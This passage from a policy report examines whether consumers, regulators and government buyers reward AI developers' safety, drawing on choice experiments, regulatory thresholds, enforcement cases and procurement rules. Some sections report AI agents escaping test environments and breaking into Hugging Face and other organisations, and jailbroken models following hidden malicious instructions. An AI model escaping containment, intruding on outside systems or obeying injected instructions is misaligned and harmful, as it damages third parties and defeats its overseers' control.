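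An AMCE can be positive even when most people would rather not have the feature. In a hypothetical experiment, chatbots differ only in whether they have been tested and in which of two prices they carry. Forty per cent of participants always choose a tested chatbot. The other 60 per cent choose the cheaper one, and if the prices are equal they take the untested one because they expect it to refuse fewer requests. When only one of the two chatbots has been tested, it is chosen every time by the first group and a quarter of the time by the second, or 55 per cent of the time overall. The AMCE is +5 points, even though 60 per cent of participants would rather have an untested chatbot at the same price. It is positive because the AMCE reflects how strongly people hold a preference as well as how many hold it, and the minority cares more about testing.

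If the researcher now gives every chatbot the same price, the second group always chooses the untested one and the AMCE falls to −10 points, even though nobody's preferences have changed. An AMCE therefore depends on which other features the researcher includes and how much they vary, so a figure from one study does not transfer easily to a market with different prices.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, give the same warning about their own results. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two AI hiring systems. The systems differed in how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, whether a human made the final decision, and what safeguards they offered.

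| Change to the hiring system | AMCE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The bias audit is the feature most like an outside safety assessment of an AI developer, and it had the smallest effect. When only one system in a pair had an audit, participants chose that system about 57 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants value things they can use themselves, such as an appeal, more than a check whose benefits are spread across everyone. If chatbot users think the same way, an audit for catastrophic risks would attract fewer customers than a button for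 deleting their data. But the audit's description did not specify who would carry it out or what would happen if the system failed, and a more demanding audit might have appealed more.

### Ethical principles in four countries

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, came closer to asking how much people value safety itself. They recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia and asked each to imagine using AI for either medical treatment, a loan application or education. Participants made 11 choices between two systems. Each system had four short descriptions of what its developers had designed it to do, drawn at random from 11 principles common in published codes of AI ethics. The principle closest to safety was *non-maleficence*, the avoidance of harm.

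The table gives the coefficients for all countries and settings combined. The last column uses the logit formula to compare a system that has the listed principle with one that has solidarity instead but is otherwise identical. Solidarity is the least popular of the 11 principles and the baseline for the coefficients.

| Principle | Coefficient | Chance of beating a system with solidarity instead |
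|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | 55.6% |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | 54.4% |
| Transparency | 0.155 | 53.9% |
| Trust | 0.150 | 53.7% |
| Non-maleficence | 0.144 | 53.6% |
| Responsibility | 0.124 | 53.1% |
| Dignity | 0.077 | 51.9% |
| Beneficence | 0.076 | 51.9% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.049 | 51.2% |
| Sustainability | 0.016 | 50.4% |
| Solidarity | 0 | 50.0% |

Privacy ranks first and avoiding harm fifth, but the principles ranked second to fifth are too close together for their order to mean much. All the effects are small. The model typically assigns a probability of about 51 per cent to the system a participant chose, only slightly better than chance.

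One reason is that people differ. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants by their pattern of choices and found one group, 8 per cent of the total, for whom avoiding harm had a coefficient of 2.08. The same formula gives such a system an 89 per cent chance of being chosen by these people. Another 13 per cent cared mostly about privacy, and 32 per cent gave moderate weight to nearly everything. The largest group, 47 per cent, had no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility, and for them the chance was 50.5 per cent. A developer that advertised its caution could therefore win over most of a small group while hardly changing the choices of nearly half the market.

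Carroll and colleagues call the largest group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to supervise AI. Some of them may instead have answered at random, which would also make them appear to have no preferences, and the only attention check the paper describes came at the beginning. A follow-up could distinguish disengaged respondents from those answering at random by adding a pair in which one system is plainly worse on every feature.

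Avoiding harm counted for roughly twice as much in medical treatment as it did overall, and for less than average in finance and education. Chinese participants gave it less weight than average and Australians gave it more. However, the Chinese coefficients were also significantly lower for privacy, fairness, trust, responsibility and freedom. More erratic choices would produce this pattern, and the Chinese participants came from a different survey panel. The experiment did not vary price, so its coefficients can't be converted into money to distinguish erratic choices from indifference, or to show what anyone would pay for a system designed to avoid harm.

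### What people say they would pay

The choice experiment in Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, did include a price. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in monthly price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the developer could train its models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. Users were willing to pay most, $11.20 a month, to keep staff from reading their conversations, and they valued privacy more for sensitive tasks. Zou works at Profound, a company that sells businesses data on how AI assistants present their brands.

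The $11.20 probably overstates what a developer could charge. Only 32 per cent of ChatGPT's users and 18 per cent of Gemini's were on a paid plan, even counting plans that an employer or school paid for. An average premium of $11.20 for one feature looks high when most users pay nothing for the whole product. Zou also left out the occasions on which people chose neither plan when estimating the coefficients, so the figure describes people who had already decided to take one. But some people who don't pay for today's subscriptions might pay for a guarantee they can't currently buy.

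People may also answer differently when they have to think of a price themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing money. Each participant considered nine tasks and typed in what they would pay to have an agent do them. They could enter any number and didn't have to give anything up, so this was not a choice experiment. The median was $5 a month and 30.5 per cent of answers were zero, but the highest was $5,000.

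People who trusted the agent more were more likely to offer a monthly payment, but among those who offered one, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 52 per cent higher odds of offering to pay. For example, if 60 per cent of people at one level of trust would pay, about 70 per cent would at the next. Expected savings predicted both whether people would pay and how much they offered. A developer may therefore gain customers by reaching a certain level of trust but be unable to charge more for exceeding it.

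Another possible explanation is that people who like the idea of an agent both rate it as trustworthy and say they would pay for it. The question was about trust in the agent to complete the task, which is closer to reliability than to the developer's conduct. Worry about privacy did not predict whether people would pay, but those who worried more offered slightly larger one-off payments. That would be strange if worry only made agents less attractive. Perhaps the agents that people expect to be most useful would also need the most personal information.

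*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports more willingness to pay for protection than some earlier research found. Participants bid for a label guaranteeing that personalised AI would not leak their data, and the average bid was close to what they should have bid under economic theory. People who chose personalisation bid more for the label than people who avoided it, although theory predicted the reverse. The label removed all uncertainty, which the paper suggests is a reason for caution. Few real certificates could do this, and none could do it for an AI catastrophe. A leak would also have cost participants money, so they were paying to protect themselves.

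### A market for lemons in the laboratory

In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested Akerlof's lemons market in an experiment. They asked 330 people to make 30 judgements about whether a mole looked cancerous, a loan should be approved or a hotel review was genuine. For each judgement, participants could answer themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90 per cent of the time and lemons about 15 per cent. Participants earned a bonus of about ten pence for every correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right.

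Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score. This score was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, as it might be if a developer had tuned its model to a benchmark. A final group faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy score and a data quality score that identified every lemon. The systems changed after each judgement, so participants could not find a good one and keep choosing it.

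The design implies how often a participant who used the scores properly would get a right answer by choosing an AI system:

| Lemons among ten systems | Names only | Accuracy score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Earlier studies suggested that people would be right 50 to 60 per cent of the time on their own. With six lemons, then, they should have done better without AI unless they had the accuracy score, so the score should have led more of them to use AI. But participants with the score handed over about as many decisions as those without it. They chose better systems when they handed decisions over, and so got 1.2 more answers right in every ten with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

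Participants who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve much over the 30 rounds. Even those who saw both scores, and so could always find a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions to AI. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

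An imperfect rating steered people towards better products, which is encouraging for the choice between developers. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The rating appeared beside every option at the moment of choice, its meaning was clear, and participants lost money by ignoring it. The hidden quality was accuracy, which participants could check after each decision, but they couldn't check a developer's protection against catastrophe that way. A rating for catastrophic risk might still influence people who saw it on the screen, but this experiment can't show whether they would accept a worse product to protect somebody else.

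### Developers' names and safety records

None of these experiments varies a developer's safety record. The hiring study and the laboratory market used unnamed systems, and Carroll and colleagues described designers' intentions without naming a company. Zou asked about real companies only in a separate part of the survey, where users ranked the providers they trusted.

In that ranking, Claude beat ChatGPT by 59 to 41 among people who ranked both, and beat Gemini by 66 to 34. But only 7 per cent of users did most of their tasks with Claude, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini. The two sets of figures cover somewhat different people, because many users did not rank Claude. Even so, being the more trusted provider does not seem to be enough to become someone's main assistant.

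Zou argues that using Claude leads people to trust it more. Among Claude's users, 76 per cent put it in their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41 per cent of people who had heard of it but did not use it. That is a difference of 35 points, compared with 24 for ChatGPT. But people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it.

A direct test would ask people to choose between two chatbots, with the developer's name, safety grade, capability and price varied independently. The name must vary separately from the grade because "Anthropic" or "Google" brings to mind much more than safety. Some combinations of name and grade would be false, such as an F for Anthropic, so researchers would have to invent the developers or tell participants that the grades were hypothetical. An experiment with invented developers would measure how much people value the grade, and one with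 real names would show whether a grade can outweigh a familiar brand. Researchers could also give half the participants the same descriptions without the grades. If the two groups' choices differed very little, telling people about safety records would be unlikely to change the market.

### Hypothetical and real choices

People generally offer more when they don't have to pay. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experiments and found that hypothetical values were about three times as high as real ones on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of only 1.35 across 28 studies, all of which had asked for real and hypothetical values in the same way. Both results can be true because a few very large exaggerations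 pull the average well above the median.

If people overstate what they would pay by a factor of 1.35, Zou's estimate of $11.20 a month would fall to $8.30. A factor of 3 would reduce it to $3.70. These corrections are rough because the factors come from other kinds of goods. Murphy and colleagues also found that people exaggerated less when asked to choose between options, which is a reason to trust choice experiments more than the survey of AI agents, where respondents typed in an amount.

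Both reviews suggest that people overstate what they would pay by more for public goods, such as clean air, than for things they would own themselves, though Murphy and colleagues call their evidence on this weak. Data privacy mostly benefits the person who pays for it, while preventing an engineered pandemic benefits everyone, including people who chose the cheaper chatbot. Stated willingness to pay for catastrophe prevention should therefore be discounted more than stated willingness to pay for privacy.

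Researchers can avoid some of the exaggeration by making bids binding. *PRISM-X* (2026) sets out a procedure in which participants talk to four AI assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. If the participant's bid for it is at least as high as the cost of providing the service, she gets the subscription at that cost, and otherwise nothing happens. Suppose someone values a subscription at £5. If she bids £2 and the cost is £3, she misses a bargain, and if she bids £9 and the cost is £8, she overpays. Her best bid is therefore £5. The same procedure would work for two assistants that differed only in a verified safety feature.

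Stated choices can predict behaviour well when the survey closely resembles the real decision. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents, and sent voters leaflets describing each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave Swiss citizens a survey with similar descriptions of hypothetical applicants, then compared the effects of features such as country of origin with those in the actual votes. The design that showed two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes, with effects that differed by about 2 percentage points on average.

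An error of 2 points would hardly matter for a feature with an effect as large as human involvement in hiring, but it would be nearly a third of the effect of the bias audit. The Swiss case was also favourable because the leaflets showed every voter the relevant features, the ballot was secret, and voters paid nothing for either answer.

By contrast, *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) found that people's choices did not always match their stated privacy preferences. The experiment involved students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were about to receive some bitcoin. Students offered free pizza for their friends' email addresses were more willing to give real ones, even if they had said they cared about privacy. Students also tended to pick whichever digital wallet was easiest to reach on the page, even if it protected their data less well than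 they said they wanted. Reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption made them less likely to protect themselves.

The students may have cared about privacy but either thought it wasn't worth the effort or didn't understand which wallet was more private. Zou's survey supports the second explanation. Almost all users were worried about privacy, but knowing how a platform used their data predicted whether they took steps to protect it. Clear information about safety could change behaviour if ignorance is the main obstacle. If the obstacle is effort, information would do little unless the safer product were also the easiest to choose.

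A purchasing manager who compares two suppliers on a checklist is much like a Swiss voter with a leaflet, so a well-designed choice experiment might predict her decision closely. Somebody installing a chatbot on a phone is more like the students. The app store doesn't list safety grades beside the price, the phone may already have an assistant, and looking for a safer one takes time. An experiment that displays safety as prominently as price will exaggerate how much safety affects this person's choice, even if she answers honestly.

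### Language models as substitute respondents

Researchers have begun using language models in place of people in choice experiments, because models are cheap and don't tire. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published political science studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. They gave five models the original participants' demographic details and the same pairs of options, then compared the answers.

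The models reproduced how often people chose options with each feature. They usually got the direction of an effect right but were much worse at estimating its size. Their errors frequently exceeded 5 percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in well-known conjoint studies. They were also less reliable on differences between groups of people, and none matched individual participants' choices to the standard the researchers had set in advance. Switching models often changed the results by more than sampling error would.

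Hung and colleagues chose inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better. But the original studies had been published and widely cited, so their findings may have been in the models' training data, which would make the results look better than they should. An experiment on developers' safety records would have no published answer for the models to recall. A simulation could help researchers find confusing questions before they recruit people. But it could not yet supply a safety coefficient, because willingness to pay depends on the sizes of two effects, and the models get sizes wrong. Every simulated buyer would also run on a model made by an AI developer, possibly one of those being compared.

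## Whom regulators act against, and on what grounds

Legislators have mostly used size to define which developers a regulator can act against. A regulator that chose its targets by safety would start with the lowest-ranked developer in that group.

### Who falls under the rules

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful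 of companies were making at the time.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times a model's active parameters times the number of word fragments in its training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, DeepSeek's published figures give

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. The presumption therefore missed a model from a developer that the AI Safety Index gives an F, while OpenAI's older GPT-4 exceeded the threshold by most outside estimates. Later DeepSeek models may exceed it too.

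The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says it has to argue from the model's capabilities. Showing that it takes good precautions would not help. Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, developers are expected to know they will cross the threshold before they finish training, and so before anyone can test the finished model.

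American states consider a developer's revenue as well as the computation it uses when deciding which rules apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a law that covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines partly as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same $500 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York originally defined large developers by computation alone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators switched to revenue and cut the maximum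 penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such requirement in the United States.

A developer with an F and revenue of $400 million thus escapes duties that one with a C+ and $600 million has to meet. Legislators have a practical reason for accepting this. They can measure computation and revenue without knowing how safe a company is, and the duties are partly a way to find that out. In Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance*, the Commission concedes that computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the best available measure for legal certainty. (It was discussing the much lower threshold for calling a model general-purpose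 at all.)

### The record since 2023

Regulators don't investigate every AI developer a law covers. Most of the prominent actions so far rest on older laws about privacy, online content or consumer protection. The table lists leading cases but leaves out many national inquiries, especially into DeepSeek and Grok. Some targets are undisclosed.

| Date | Authority | Target | Stated ground | Trigger |
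|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | OpenAI | Unlawful use of personal data, no age checks | Data leak |
| July 2023 | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | OpenAI | Possible harm to consumers, data security | Complaint and data leak |
| January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | DeepSeek | Unclear handling of personal data | Sudden popularity, complaint, data held in China |
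| September 2025 | FTC | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others | Effects of companion chatbots on children | Reports of harm, wide use by teenagers |
| January 2026 | UK, EU, California and others | X and xAI | Sexual images of real people, including children | Public incident |
| August 2026 | European Commission | More than 30 firms, not named | Safety, copyright and training data | New powers, missing documents, incidents |
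| Summer 2026 | FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Unfair or deceptive acts, harm to consumers | Not stated |
| October 2026 | Eight US states | OpenAI | Misleading safety claims, harm to minors | Reported harm to users |
| October 2026 | European Commission | OpenAI, Anthropic | Possible failure to assess risks | Agents' break-ins |
| November 2026 | California | OpenAI | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Agents' break-ins |

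Italy's cases against OpenAI and DeepSeek began with similar concerns about personal data but ended differently. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service, then restored it about a month later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI contested the decision. In January 2025 the authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and within days the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's nationality mattered mainly because of where the data were stored and because the company refused to accept the authority's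 jurisdiction. The authority did not claim that DeepSeek's models were more dangerous than OpenAI's.

Around the turn of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images, many of which appeared publicly on X. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom investigated X as a platform that has to deal with illegal content, but said a gap in the law prevented it from investigating the creation of such images in the separate Grok app. In The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, Bonta says his office is building up its own expertise in AI.

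### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes those break-ins to a set-up error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, that gave the models real internet access.

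The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August and used it that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding requests for information. One covered developers' security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. This second set is the only action in the table that clearly selected companies for poor disclosure, and disclosure is much of what scorecards grade. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether they had low grades. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and stresses that a request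 is not a finding of wrongdoing.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the safety requests to models escaping from test environments. The Commission might have sent similar questions anyway, because its powers had only just begun. The link is clearer for the requests that followed in October. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

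The Commission's legal case is uncertain. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts some research done before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during testing. But developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks that arise from development, according to KultureGeek. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so the Commission may find it easier to base a case on the other. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

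The FTC's inquiry is broader, and its trigger is harder to establish. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and had opened it in the summer, which could be before or after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A senior official told ABC News for *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that it concerned unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency sought marketing material and documents about security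 incidents and safeguards, and that other companies would receive demands later. The first two companies subpoenaed were therefore the two with known break-ins.

### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over ordinary use of ChatGPT. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, the states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe for young people, failed to disclose that it could reinforce delusions or give dangerous medical advice, and collected children's data without proper safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

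The eight suits are weaker evidence of a consensus than they appear. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states used the same lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Many of the claims also resemble those about social networks that Meta settled in August. The states may have sued OpenAI partly because a legal argument that had just worked against Meta also applied to ChatGPT. Partisanship is a less likely explanation. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, but Arizona's is a Democrat, and so is Bonta, who filed his own suit a month later.

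California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept the models under control. The complaint relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to companies of any size. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give him full details.

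OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Break-ins by the models of Anthropic, which is also based in San Francisco, partly support that objection. But the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents over roughly two and a half days, whereas KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's models used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Without knowing what he asked Anthropic, outsiders cannot tell whether he judged it by the same standard.

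### Targets compared with grades

By a rough count, the experts' grades predict these actions badly. Each row of the table counts once for every developer it names. OpenAI has seven actions, Anthropic and xAI two each, Google, Meta and DeepSeek one each, and Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral none. The totals differ in 29 of the 36 possible pairs of these developers. In 22 of those 29 pairs, the company with the *better* grade in July 2026 faced more actions. Without OpenAI, the same is true of 15 of 21 pairs.

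The better-graded developers probably attract regulators because they tend to be large American companies with many users in the places whose authorities appear in the table, not because of their grades. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Regulators can also treat size as a ground in itself. According to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*, the Commission said in 2026 that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a status that would bring further duties.

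The number of users a company has does not by itself explain whom regulators act against, however. Google and Meta reach billions of people, yet each appears in the table only once, in a study of several companies. Incidents match the listed actions better than user numbers do. None of those actions named Anthropic until its models' break-ins became a concern. Its grade can't explain that change, because it had the highest grade in both December 2025 and July 2026, with almost the same score.

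xAI seems at first to support the opposite view, since it has an F and faced investigations on several continents. But in the December edition, the last before the Grok scandal, it ranked fourth of eight, ahead of Meta and DeepSeek. Its later F for current harms was partly a response to the images that regulators were already investigating. To test whether grades predict enforcement, one has to use grades from before the incident. For the same reason, the July edition says nothing about the summer's break-ins, because its evidence stops at 3 June.

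The count also treats an information request and a lawsuit as equal, and a few undisclosed inquiries could change it. The FTC's 2023 inquiry into OpenAI, for instance, became public through a leaked document. Each authority's legal powers cover only part of what the experts grade, so a developer could fail most of the index without breaking any law these authorities enforce.

Regulators' reliance on incidents may also penalise openness. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, but Anthropic's break-ins became widely known because Anthropic disclosed them. A company that ran similar tests and kept quiet could have avoided the attention. The AI Act and the state laws require companies to report incidents, but this reduces the advantage of keeping quiet only if authorities can detect companies that fail to report.

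### What officials say about developers

There appears to be no published survey in which regulators rank AI developers by safety. The closest evidence is what individual officials say in interviews and briefings, where they may be trying to influence the companies.

Bonta's remarks about OpenAI show how little a favourable comment can predict. In September 2025 he told Bloomberg that he was "encouraged" by the company's actions and by a recent conversation with its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Fourteen months later he sued OpenAI. He may not have changed his mind, since the interview was about children and the suit is about agents, and an official can approve of a developer on one kind of safety while suing it over another.

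Companies that cooperated also came under scrutiny. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier praised OpenAI for offering access to a new cybersecurity model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that talks with Anthropic about Mythos had not reached that stage after four or five meetings. By October both companies, which had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, were answering questions about break-ins. Meta, which refused to sign the code, does not appear in the reports of planned proceedings.

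Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, came closer to naming a criterion. According to cash.ch, she told reporters that companies' warnings of catastrophe might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Taken literally, that standard would give developers another reason to avoid tests that could show their systems are dangerous.

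### Governments' own tests

Government evaluators could give regulators a better basis for comparing developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models, often under voluntary agreements that give them access before release, but neither can fine a developer or block a product.

Government comparisons of AI models rarely rank the companies that make them. In May 2024 AISI published tests of five models, identified only by colours, and found that simple tricks could overcome the safeguards of all five. Readers couldn't tell which developer had dealt with the problem best.

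CAISI did name models in September 2025, when it compared three from DeepSeek with four American ones. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. These large differences agree with the experts' low opinion of DeepSeek. But in its AI plan the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so CAISI chose developers by nationality, and the Commerce Department had an interest in promoting American AI. Because CAISI grouped the American models together, the results also give little indication of which American developer was safest.

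The clearest result of government testing is that developers have fixed flaws in their systems. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. No enforcement action in the table cites an AISI or CAISI comparison as its grounds. Italy acted against DeepSeek on privacy grounds, eight months before CAISI published its results on the company's models.

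The European Commission, by contrast, has the power to act but little access to the models. When The Decoder wrote about Mythos, AISI was the only European authority that had tested it directly. The Commission can now run its own evaluation if a company's answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq, and etailment reports that it is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. It could then compare developers on evidence it had collected itself and order changes without waiting for another break-in.

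## How governments choose AI suppliers

Government buyers, unlike regulators, can turn a developer down without waiting for an incident or proving that it broke a law, so their choices could follow a safety ranking more closely than enforcement does. In early 2026, however, the US Defense Department expelled Anthropic, which had the best grade in the AI Safety Index. The department also approved xAI's Grok for classified work, although Grok had reportedly worried the government's own reviewers.

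### What the federal rules ask for

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets two criteria for the large language models that US agencies buy. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the memorandum (M-26-04) to implement the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means that its developer has not deliberately built in partisan judgements, unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

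Truth-seeking corresponds to safety in the sense of reliable answers, and neutrality is a political criterion. Neither criterion would stop an agency from buying a model that helped people make pathogens.

M-26-04 requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a channel for complaints and a "card" that summarises the model's training, known risks and test results. Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, such as the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers, bias test results, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies may also use these documents to compare bids on other grounds if they announce this in advance. A buyer worried about cyberattacks could therefore give credit for a thorough card, but M-26-04 doesn't require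 this.

The rules exempt national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to these systems where practicable. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending those contracts.

Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors largely assess themselves. M-26-04 sets no minimum level of detail for the cards and does not require independent evaluation, so a vendor can answer in generalities or choose flattering benchmarks. Hickok also complains that reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. That complaint is only partly fair, because Vought also tells agencies to set up their own process for employees to report violations.

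Her objection about existing contracts is harder to answer, because most leading developers already had contracts. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. Hickok's organisation, which campaigns on federal AI purchasing, joined a coalition that told OMB that Grok violated the executive order. The coalition cited answers that promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. If the government had chosen suppliers based on truth-seeking, such complaints should have put the contract at risk, but Hickok found that the administration kept expanding Grok's use.

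### Grok's reviewers and its buyers

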